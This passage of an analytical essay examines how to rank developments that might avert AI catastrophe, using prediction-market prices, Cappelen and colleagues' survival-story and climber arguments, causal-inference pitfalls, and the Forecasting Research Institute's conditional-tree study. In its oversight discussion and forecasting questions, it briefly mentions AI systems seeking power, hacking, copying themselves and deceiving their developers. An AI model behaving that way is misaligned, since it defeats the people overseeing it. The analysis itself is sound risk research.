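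A third version replaced the stories with tags, any number of which can be part of the reason. The highest in May 2026 were "Brakes hit" (52%), "Huge alignment effort" (49%) and "Slow and gradual capability gains" (48%). The probabilities of all thirteen tags on Manifold added up to 410%, so the 25 traders seem to have expected about four to apply at once. Allowing several reasons is a more natural way to think about history, because important events rarely have one cause. Several people had complained that the stories in the original were not really alternatives.

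The difference is large for anyone who campaigns to slow AI down. In February 2026, the two stories about deliberately delaying AI had a combined 9%, while the tags in May showed 52%. Some of the gap may come from the different traders and dates. But both figures could also be about right if a slowdown is part of most good futures and the main reason for few of them.

Jennifer, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, made a more thorough attempt to rearrange the list. She thought the stories were too tangled to act on, so she rewrote them and grouped them by what a person should do if each were true. She did not endorse the resulting probabilities, which come from earlier prices than those above.

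| What the stories imply | Total price |
|---|---|
| Treat today's language models as a kind of first contact, and start teaching and learning from them | 32% |
| Keep your day job and watch television | 20% |
| Race to find alternatives to the present approach | 13% |
| Ignore the current hype and plan for the next 5 to 200 years | 10.4% |
| Prepare to fight the machines | 2% |
| Other | 22.6% |

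She then asked which stories depend mainly on luck, meaning they would work even if nobody did anything especially competent. These stories had 74% of the probability outside the catch-all. No theme stands out like this in the original list, because luck is spread over many stories with modest probabilities. Four of them, with probabilities between 4% and 9% each, came to 27% when she combined them into one story in which alignment is fairly easy and nobody has to make a special effort.

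This grouping depends on her reading of the stories, and she worried that her rewrites had changed their meaning. Someone else might put "AI does the alignment research for us" under competence, since a person has to organise the research and check the results. Still, her groups are more useful than fifteen separate stories to someone choosing what to do.

### Survival stories

One can make a shorter list by starting from the argument for the danger and asking where it could fail. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" covers extinction, near-extinction and a severe loss of autonomy, and humanity has to avoid all three for a few thousand years.

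Two of their four survival stories deny the first premise. In one, the technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. The authors doubt this, partly because AI may not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of AIs with roughly human abilities could be enough if they were in charge of much of the economy and its weapons. Sceptics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that the supply of human data will run out. The authors think those obstacles matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

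In a cultural plateau, humanity bans AI research. Governments would first have to agree that the danger is real, then forgo the profits, then trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but the likely ones are too small to be convincing. The paper also admits that no accident has restrained a technology for a thousand years.

In the other two stories, the second premise is false. In the alignment story, powerful AIs leave humanity alone because their goals give them no reason to destroy it. They would not have to love anyone. An AI that only wanted to study mathematics or explore space might be safe enough, except that it would still need resources that people also need. And if a harmless AI left for space, the companies would build one they could use instead.

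In the oversight story, dangerous AIs exist but people reliably detect and disable them. This protection has to last, and even a 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to about a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection. Humanity dies only if every layer fails:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 fail)

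If each layer has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If the chance is 10%, the risk is about 66%, and if it is 90%, the risk is 0.01%. They conclude that anyone who puts the risk below 5% needs to be very confident in particular stories. For example, if there is a 20% chance that both plateaus fail, there must be at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works.

Their arithmetic has two slips, neither of which affects the main argument. For someone who gives each layer between 5% and 25%, they put the risk at between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%. They also write that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. It is only about three times as high, and 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of destruction.

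The bigger difficulty for a ranking is that a story's success rate is not the same as its contribution. One imaginary judge, an "alignment fan", gives the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The other columns follow by multiplication.

| Survival story | Chance of success if earlier layers fail | Chance that it saves humanity | Share of all survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 13% |
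| Ban | 20% | 18% | 23% |
| Alignment | 50% | 36% | 46% |
| Oversight | 40% | 14.4% | 18% |

Oversight ranks above the ban in the first column but below it in the others, because oversight has a chance to work only after everything else has failed. The last column corresponds to Yudkowsky's prices.

The order of the layers also affects the credit. The judge who gives every layer 50% credits the technical plateau with half of all futures and oversight with about 6%. If the order were reversed, the same judge would credit oversight with half. The paper compares this to being stranded on an island when two companies both send boats. You board the first boat, but the second would have saved you as well. The paper says it doesn't matter which company gets the credit. That is right for the total risk, but a ranking consists entirely of such credit, so it changes with the order.

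One also can't rank these stories by how much risk they leave, because each is by definition a way of surviving and so leaves none. A ranking has to compare the developments that would make each story more likely, such as monitoring tools for oversight or legal rights for AIs to reduce conflict.

### Closing one path

A list of developments also needs a list of dangers, because there may be more than one route to the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues mention a rogue AI and the misuse of AI by terrorists as two of the most obvious, and define a technical plateau as preventing both. An alignment method, in the ordinary sense, would prevent only the first, because an AI that does what its user wants could still help a terrorist.

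A probability tree with invented numbers shows the consequence. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 contain extremely powerful AI. In 20 of those, a rogue AI destroys humanity. In 20% of the remaining 30, or 6 futures, somebody uses AI to destroy humanity. The total risk is therefore 26%.

A perfect alignment method would leave a risk of 10%. It would prevent the 20 rogue cases, but those futures would still contain powerful AI, so misuse would occur in 20% of all 50 futures with powerful AI, or 10 in 100. Subtracting only the 20 rogue cases gives 6%, which is too low because it omits misuse in those 20 futures. A technical plateau would reduce the risk to zero because powerful AI would never be developed.

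A measure against one danger can make another worse. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They note that this doesn't make it wrong to prevent accidents. But "better safety technology" and "a ban after an accident" shouldn't be listed as though neither affected the other's chances.

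### How dividing an entry changes its rank

Yudkowsky warned traders in his market not to take the length of the list as evidence of a good outcome. He had written fifteen ways for things to go well and none for things to go badly, and people tend to give a possibility more total probability when you divide it into many parts and leave the alternative whole.

Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues studied it with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. When they removed branches from a tree of reasons why a car might not start, people moved too little of the missing probability to "all other problems". Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later explained such results with support theory, in which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how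 much evidence comes to mind:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of a candidate usually brings more evidence to mind than naming it as a whole. If "humanity solves alignment" has a support of 3 and its rival has 7, its judged probability is 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30%. If the list instead names three methods of solving alignment, each with a support of 1.5, their combined judged probability is 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 7), or 39%, without any new facts about alignment.

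The survival stories have a similar weakness. Someone who has no idea how likely each of the four layers is to work, and so gives each one 50%, gets a risk of 6.25%. The same person would get about 3% if alignment were divided into two layers, or 12.5% if the two plateaus were merged. The authors mention that one could add a layer for other survival stories, which at 50% would also bring the risk down to about 3%. They hoped that focusing on survival would make optimists defend their assumptions, but every extra story lets optimists multiply by another probability and get a lower estimate of the risk.

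Splitting one candidate into several can change the order of a list even when everyone's estimates are consistent. In the February 2026 prices, three of Yudkowsky's stories are versions of roughly the same development, in which existing approaches to alignment turn out to be good enough: a simple method works, ordinary alignment work is easier than he predicts, or AI does the research.

| Entry | As Yudkowsky listed it | With similar stories merged | With the simple method divided in three |
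|---|---|---|---|
| Existing approaches are good enough | 19%, 9% and 9% | 37% | About 6%, 6%, 6%, 9% and 9% |
| AI advances slowly enough | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Something not on the list | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Humanity deliberately delays AI | 6% and 3% | 9% | 6% and 3% |

In the original list, the simple method narrowly beats slow progress. Merging the similar stories leaves slow progress a distant second, and dividing the simple method into three versions puts slow progress first. The traders' beliefs are the same in every column. If the unpacking effect also applied, the divided entries would gain further probability.

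The best protection is to ask for the probabilities in stages. Judges can first divide 100% among a few broad groups, including a catch-all, and then divide each group's share among its members. They then compare broad groups only with each other, and likewise specific alignment methods, so a group cannot gain probability just because somebody thought of more versions of it.

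## Telling what a development would cause from what it would reveal

The probability of catastrophe if a candidate development happens, P(U|c), can badly mislead someone who is deciding what to bring about, because it reflects what the development would reveal as well as what it would cause. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty on AI when AI already frightens them, so news of a treaty is partly evidence that things are going badly. Someone could be right to campaign for a treaty and also right to worry more on hearing that governments had signed it.

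An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the world is either dangerous, meaning AI is hard to control, or safe, meaning AI is fairly easy to control. Nobody knows for certain which it is, but governments have some idea.

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this kind of world | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 60% | 10% |
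| Risk of catastrophe without the treaty | 50% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 35% | 3% |

The treaty lowers the risk in both dangerous and safe worlds. But out of 100 worlds, governments sign it in 18 dangerous ones and 7 safe ones, so 72% of the worlds with a treaty are dangerous, compared with 16% (12 of 75) of the worlds without one.

Someone who learns of a treaty should therefore put the risk at 0.72 × 35% + 0.28 × 3%, or about 26%. Someone who learns there is no treaty should put it at 0.16 × 50% + 0.84 × 5%, or about 12%.

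Now suppose somebody could bring about the treaty whether or not the world is dangerous. The chance of a dangerous world would stay at 30%, because signing the treaty doesn't make AI harder to control.

| | With a treaty | Without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on learning whether there is one | 26% | 12% |
| Risk if someone decides whether there is one | 12.6% | 18.5% |

In the first row, the treaty appears to double the risk, but it actually cuts the risk by about a third. Even if the link between danger and signing were weaker, with governments signing in only 20% of dangerous worlds, the treaty would still look slightly harmful, at 17.8% against 17.4%.

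### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference. Whereas P(U|c) is for someone who merely observes c, P(U|do(c)) is the probability of U if someone intervenes to make c happen, overriding whatever normally decides it and leaving the rest of the world as it was. With z standing for the kind of world, the two formulas are:

P(U|c) = sum over z of P(U|c, z) × P(z|c)

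P(U|do(c)) = sum over z of P(U|c, z) × P(z)

They differ only in the last term. An observer uses c as a clue to what kind of world this is, but someone who makes c happen has learned nothing from it. (The second formula is correct only if z includes every common cause of c and U.)

Medicine has the same problem. The blogger Dynomight gives an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner and smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

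The bias can also make a useless candidate look good. Suppose that competent governments run 30% of worlds and have a 60% chance of signing a treaty, while other governments have a 10% chance. The risk is 5% under competent governments and 20% under the others, and the treaty has no effect on the risk. Someone who learned that a treaty had been signed would then estimate the risk at about 9%, against nearly 18% without one. A campaigner who relied on those figures could waste years on the treaty.

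The 26% suits a forecaster who wants to know how worried to be. Similarly, a study of "conditional trees" did not require causal links because it was looking for the most informative forecasting questions. A funder needs to know the effect of bringing the treaty about, and even the 5.9-point difference in the second row may overstate that effect. Funding can bring about a treaty only where governments would not have signed one anyway, and those worlds are mostly safe. The treaty would lower the risk there from 12.2% to 8.1%, or by about 4 points.

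### Markets that seem to give advice

Conditional prediction markets are one possible way to get these numbers. Traders bet on an outcome and get their money back unless some other event happens first. In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Hanson proposes comparing the price of a bet on war if the United States moves troops with the price if it doesn't. He calls government by such markets "futarchy". For AI risk, one market could take bets on catastrophe if governments sign a treaty, and another could take bets on catastrophe if they don't.

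Perfect traders would price the treaty markets at 26% and 12%, and a government that followed those prices would reject a treaty that helps. Anders_H made this objection in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. Dynomight gives the example of markets on nuclear war if Donald Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider whether the order might lead American and Russian forces to clash, as they should, but they would also take it as a sign that Trump was in the mood to do other dangerous things.

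Letting the market make the decision does not solve this. Dynomight imagines a market that flips whichever of two coins has the higher price and cancels all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A sensible trader may still pay more for B, because other people might discover which kind of coin it is. They will bid it up if it always lands heads, so the bet will pay, and abandon it if it always lands tails, so the trader will get a refund.

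Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's account of how Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders. They bid coin B's price far above coin A's before Bailey revealed the truth about coin B, a day before the market closed.

Hanson agrees that relying on such prices would be a mistake, but he thinks the problem is avoidable because it arises only when new information comes out after traders set the price and before somebody makes the decision. He recommends letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision just before making it so that traders needn't fear later surprises. If the date is uncertain, there can be a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

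This works in the treaty example. If everyone learns that the world is dangerous before the final prices form, the market will show a 35% risk with the treaty and 50% without it. In a safe world it will show 3% and 5%. Either way, the market correctly shows that the treaty helps. But this works only if traders know whatever the governments know. It would be hard to persuade a government to let officials bet on its secret assessments of AI, and the negotiations would probably take years, with news arriving throughout.

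If a lottery decides whether a policy goes ahead, the decision reveals nothing about the state of the world, so a probability conditional on it also reflects only what the policy would cause. Dynomight accepts this kind of remedy but warns that every remedy has drawbacks. A city could choose bus routes by lottery, but no government will decide by lottery whether to sign an arms treaty.

One reader replied to Dynomight that the distortion mainly affects options that are unlikely to win, because traders can bid on those knowing that they will probably get their money back. On this view, the best option might still win. That is somewhat reassuring for a government with one decision to make, but it is little help in ranking AI developments, because many of them are unlikely and the ranking needs a sound estimate for each.

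### Asking about the policy directly

Without a lottery, judges can estimate the risk separately for each kind of world and then weight the estimates by how likely each kind was to begin with, as in the treaty example with its 30% and 70%. Naming the common cause is the hard part, because no one can look up whether a world is "dangerous". Judges should also avoid holding fixed anything that the candidate would change. If a treaty works by slowing the race between companies, comparing worlds with equally fast races would hide its main benefit.

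A simpler approach is to describe the situation, add the policy and ask how the risk changes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) did roughly this for the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

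The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The researchers then asked about 13 possible advances in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When the experts assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test, the median rose to 1.5%.

To judge the safeguards, the experts first had to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, which raised the median to 1.25%. They then had to assume two safeguards were in place. Companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and major economies would make firms that sell synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%.

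The comparison between 1.25% and 0.4% is useful because both estimates assume the same AI abilities. If the researchers had asked only about the risk given mandatory screening, some experts might have taken the screening as a sign that AI had become dangerous. Experts could still have inferred other things from the question, such as that governments had acted after an attack. The 0.4% also assumes both measures are in place, so it doesn't show what either would achieve alone.

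The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to interpret as an effect. A test score does no harm itself, and the experts had to imagine AI reaching it by early 2026, though most of them expected that to happen after 2030. Anyone who learned that AI was years ahead of expectations would also expect other dangerous abilities by 2028. But when it emerged that AI had reached that score by April 2025, TIME reported that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, as though the whole increase were an effect of AI.

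A later survey gives reason to doubt the size of the increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists after AI had passed the virology test. The median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. The respondents were mostly different people and the question was slightly broader, but a fivefold increase should have been visible.

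The same people predicted the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Their median forecast was that 27% of those with access to language models would complete all three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

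The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. But the experts imagined half of non-experts making influenza, while only 5% of those in the trial completed three preliminary tasks. The experts may be nearly right about how effective the safeguards would be in that scenario, but the safeguards may still prevent far less harm in reality, where there may be less extra risk to remove.

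### The same agreement by different routes

The one recorded answer to Aorou's question put widespread agreement about the danger first, but people could reach such agreement in more than one way. Scientists might persuade one another by argument, or an AI disaster might persuade everybody. Suppose that someone gives these estimates:

| What happens | Chance | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by argument | 5% | 8% |
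| Agreement after a disaster | 15% | 24% |
| No agreement | 80% | 15% |

The average risk given agreement is 20%, which makes agreement look worse than no agreement. Most of that risk comes from cases where a disaster led to the agreement, and no decent campaigner would try to cause a disaster. The 8% risk when agreement comes from argument is more relevant to someone who plans to persuade people. Even that figure may overstate the benefit of agreement, because a world that listens to arguments is probably safer in other ways.

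Agreement reached after a disaster may do more good than agreement reached by argument. If the risk after a disaster would be 40% without agreement, then agreement removes 16 points and leaves 24%. The remaining risk is high because the starting position was worse. The list should therefore have a separate entry for each kind of agreement, one of which might read "agreement by 2030, before any AI accident has killed 1,000 people".

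### When people disagree about the sign

People disagree about whether some candidates would lower the risk at all. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that many safety measures could raise it. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up, who is certain to fall eventually and asks for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher before she falls. It would be kinder to refuse, because a fall from four feet may only break a few bones.

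Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

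It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety needs precision that destruction doesn't. Even if AI helps with safety, they expect the balance between protection and danger to fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough. These are reasons to expect failures, but they are far from showing that a failure is certain.

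Other critics reject the second premise, because people can limit the damage when AI fails. The reply is that damage is often harder to undo than to prevent, and that some measures both delay failure and soften it. But the paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, since the climber could grab them on the way down. Many real measures may be more like handles than chalk.

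A third group considers failures after the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save it. The authors reply that AI is less predictable than this, and that losing the village might frighten the town into protecting itself.

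So a great deal depends on what people learn from small disasters. Suppose an early failure has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe and a late failure has a 20% chance. A safety measure prevents the early failure and has a 40% chance of preventing the late one, so the risk with the measure is 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. Without it, the early failure happens, and the survivors either give up dangerous AI for good or carry on until the late failure happens.

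| Chance that an early failure makes people stop | Risk without the measure | Risk with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 12% |
| 80% | 5.9% | 12% |

The measure helps if that chance is below about 49% and does harm if it is higher. The table leaves out the people who die in the early failure, which is a serious omission for anyone considering whether to allow one. Cappelen and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that a small failure would be too mild to stop AI development and only a larger one would end it. They call this somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

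In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the paper overlooks the main measure people like Yudkowsky want, a pause or halt to AI. A halt would be more like bringing the climber down than giving her chalk. The paper does mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of its argument, so someone who accepts the argument could rank a halt higher and some technical safety work lower.

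Averaging would hide a dispute like this. If one judge believes the first row of the table and another believes the second, their estimates of the measure's effect nearly cancel out, and the measure appears to do nothing. It is better to record both estimates, along with how likely each judge thinks a small disaster is to make people stop, since that is where they disagree.

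## Collecting the probabilities and measuring each candidate

The next step after listing developments is to ask people for probabilities and use their answers to rank the list. Probably the most detailed attempt to do this for AI risk ran at the Forecasting Research Institute from May 2022 to October 2023. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the earlier events that would most change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which they defined as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. This is much narrower than most meanings of "doom", since it excludes permanent disempowerment and any disaster with 5,000 or more survivors.

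A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's estimate of the risk and divides at each event into a branch where the event happens and a branch where it doesn't. Each branch ends in a new estimate. The researchers wanted events for the tree that were fairly likely and very informative.

### From interviews to questions

They began by interviewing 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters, and 21 were experts, mostly on AI risk, whom the researchers found through their funders and contacts. Thirteen of the experts put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. As a group, they were more worried than the experts in an earlier tournament at the same institute, whose median estimate was 3%.

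Each interviewee gave a probability of the catastrophe and then suggested events that would change it a lot if they happened by a given date, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. The events had to be at least 10% likely, and anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions would win $1,000. Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. The interviewers asked how much each chosen event would change the estimate but not how likely the event was, which they later regretted.

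A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions, but never finished wording some of them. One expert's suggestion, "conflicts that cause you to shut down AI system", became a question about whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it has done at least one of seven things on its own, such as hacking, taking over a bank account or spreading copies of itself. The team also adjusted thresholds so that no answer would be obvious in advance. That is sensible when the aim is to learn something, but it means they partly designed the questions to score well.

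The interviews did produce new ideas. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' suggestions about alignment with questions already on forecasting platforms, and judged that existing questions mostly or wholly covered only two.

### Getting the numbers

Careful forecasts on 75 questions would have taken each person about 25 hours, so the researchers filtered the list first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for the experts. This left eleven questions, including two picked at random from the bottom half to check whether the filter worked. The researchers also added two popular questions from Metaculus.

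The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the thirteen questions. Eleven experts also took part, but they had less time and answered only three or six questions each, so every question got four to six expert answers. In a later survey, the superforecasters judged eight more platform questions and two of the study's own that the filter had rejected.

For each question, people gave P(c) and P(U|c), having already given their baseline. Rearranging the rule that ties these figures together gives the risk if the event doesn't happen:

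P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) ÷ (1 − P(c))

Some people's answers are inconsistent. Suppose somebody puts the baseline risk of catastrophe at 1%, gives an event a 20% chance and says the risk would be 10% if it happened. The chance of both the event and the catastrophe would then be 2%, which is twice the chance of the catastrophe alone. The survey software checked for this and asked people to revise such answers, and the researchers wrote to anyone whose answers were still inconsistent. Forecasters often needed the prompt at first, even though they were unusually practised at estimating probabilities.

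The check only catches contradictions. Someone who guesses 5%, 20% and 10% passes it, whether or not there was any thought behind the numbers.

### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, or VOI, which is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from finding out whether the event happens:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

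KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no event, with a new estimate p and an old estimate q, it is:

KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

KL is how much of an accuracy score a forecaster would expect to lose by keeping an old estimate after learning something that justifies a new one. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. KL is zero if the estimate doesn't change. It depends heavily on proportional change, so a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% counts about fifty times as much as a rise from 20% to 21%.

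VOI averages this over both possible answers. It is difficult to compare between people, because someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. The researchers therefore divided each person's VOI by the most that person could possibly learn, which is what they would gain from being told outright whether the catastrophe will happen:

maximum VOI = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

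The resulting percentage is the share of a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe that they expect the answer to remove.

In the earlier example of the halt, the alignment method and the audits, the baseline is 20% and the maximum VOI is 0.500. The alignment method's VOI is 0.15 × 0.0553 + 0.85 × 0.0014, or about 0.0095, which is 1.9% of the maximum.

| Candidate | Chance of coming about | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
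|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | 15% | 8% | 22.1% | 1.9% |
| Mandatory audits | 50% | 17% | 23% | 0.56% |
| Verified global halt | 2% | 4% | 20.3% | 0.45% |

The halt ranks last, as it did by expected contribution, because it almost certainly won't happen and we would learn little from confirming that. If its probability were 3%, its score would be 0.68% and it would rank above the audits.

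VOI also doesn't measure direction. "Mandatory audits" and "no mandatory audits" have the same score, because finding out whether one happens also settles the other. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the event is desirable.

### What the two groups found informative

The experts' average baseline was 16.8% and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. The table gives each group's average share of maximum VOI for ten of the questions. The figure in brackets is the average relative risk, P(U|c) ÷ P(U), the factor by which people would multiply their estimate if the event happened.

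| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% (23) | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% (13) | 1.26% (1.9) |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% (2.5) | 0.64% (1.2) |
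| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 1.59% (2.4) | 3.00% (1.4) |
| By 2030, specialists agree that small groups could one day afford to make a germ capable of causing extinction | 1.37% (1.9) | 0.18% (0.8) |
| By 2030, there is a finding that a leading company's AI was deceptive | 0.98% (3.2) | 0.85% (1.1) |
| By 2070, spending on AI is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% (1.3) | 10.19% (4.2) |
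| By 2070, there is still no aligned artificial general intelligence | 0.37% (0.8) | 14.71% (1.5) |
| By 2040, a machine matches graduate students in a two-hour exam | 0.14% (1.0) | 4.19% (1.4) |
| By 2030, AI does a large amount of buying for companies without human involvement | 0.02% (1.0) | 0.98% (1.6) |

The superforecasters seemed to learn most from AI doing visible damage, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had solved alignment. The experts expected to learn far more from the later questions than from those for 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63%, which is a problem for anyone who needs a warning soon. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043) and held when any one question or person was removed.

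The absence of an aligned AI illustrates that VOI does not measure direction. On average, the experts took this absence as bad news, while the superforecasters took it as slightly good news. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters were imagining a world with no such AI at all, aligned or not. Both groups' scores are still positive, so a table of scores alone would not show the disagreement.

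In the study's headline comparison, its own questions about the years to 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025). Its questions about later years were eleven times as informative, but this result could more easily have been due to chance (p = .10).

The study's questions had a ninefold advantage over weak competition. The platform questions were chosen because many people had forecast on them, and two scored 0.00%: whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster and whether AI could make a good film on request. Most of the study's own questions had already passed a filter that used the same superforecasters' opinions. The result is decent evidence that popularity is a bad guide to what is worth forecasting, but weaker evidence for hour-long interviews, because a quicker search for informative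 questions might have done as well. The study's questions for 2030 also averaged only 1.2% of the maximum, so learning the answer to a typical one would leave a superforecaster almost as uncertain as before.

### How much depends on one person

The superforecasters' second-highest score, for AI shutting people out of ordinary life, came almost entirely from one of the eight. This person gave the catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the event a 0.5% chance, but would raise the chance of catastrophe a hundredfold, to 10%, if the event happened. That implies a 0.05% chance of both happening, which is half of this person's total risk of catastrophe. This person's score for the event is 25% of the maximum.

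The other seven thought the event was much more likely, at 18% on average, but on average it would not have changed their estimates. Three said it would make no difference and one said it would lower the risk. The average score among the seven must have been about 0.5%. The average relative risk of 13 comes from one answer of 100 and seven answers averaging 1.

McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because, in a tiny sample, one unusual person may represent a real faction. This argument is reasonable, and the median would have hidden that faction completely. The median may already have hidden one such faction when the filter ranked questions by the superforecasters' median and rejected the question about a million deaths. That question later got the highest average of all, again because of one person.

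The researchers also tried two other ways of scoring. One standardised each person's answers, so that people who gave high scores to everything didn't count for more. The other was a resampling exercise, in which a computer drew many new samples from the answers and counted how often each question beat the others. The superforecasters' answers produced these winners:

| Method | Best question for 2030 | Best question for 2050–2070 |
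|---|---|---|
| Average share of maximum | People shut out of ordinary life | A million deaths and an ineffective response |
| Standardised scores | Extinction-level germs | High spending with little attention to safety |
| Resampling | People shut out of ordinary life (wins 83% of comparisons) | Shutdown of a power-seeking AI (wins 87%) |

For the later years, three defensible methods applied to the same answers each ranked a different question first. No difference between any two questions' average scores was statistically significant in either group. Among the experts' later questions, the comparison closest to significance was between the top and bottom questions (p = .638).

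The random check suggested that the filter was unreliable. One of the two questions from the bottom half, about AI buying things for companies, ranked second among the experts' seven questions for 2030. The colleagues who stood in for the experts had ranked the 2030 questions in nearly the reverse of the experts' order. So the roughly 60 questions that nobody examined carefully may include better ones than those in the table.

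The superforecasters didn't agree very well with themselves either. On the 2030 questions, their one-minute scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with their 20-minute scores from about two months later. All of them gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero in the first round, but it ranked second in the next. Some change is reasonable, since 20 minutes of thought ought to change a few minds and some questions had been reworded. On the later questions the correlation was 0.99, probably largely because one person gave the million-deaths question an enormous score both times. For most of the other later questions, the correlation across people was between 0.1 and 0.4.

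### Sixteen futures

Because separate scores can't show what happens when several events occur together, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four events: people shut out of ordinary life, extinction-level germs, a million deaths with an ineffective response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of catastrophe if it occurred. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%, and each person could see the baseline their answers implied.

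The group's estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. Multiplying the four separate relative risks gives about 1,400, which would take a baseline of 0.25% to well over 100%. This product is too high because the events overlap: a world where AI has killed a million people is likely to be one where it has sought power. The outlying answers also inflate the separate averages. Multiplying the relative risks of several warning signs that appear in one year would therefore overstate their combined effect.

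The exercise may have changed people's baselines. The group's figure rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. One person went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of events in the intervening months or because imagining the scenarios made them seem more real. But those two changes could raise the average only to about 0.8%. The rest of the increase seems to come from the arithmetic, since the researchers averaged the chances of the combinations and the risks within them separately before multiplying.

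### Warning signs are not remedies

Interviewers asked by default for signs that the risk was rising. They asked for hopeful signs only occasionally, for example when someone's estimate was already very high. The top of the study's ranking is therefore not a list of things to work on.

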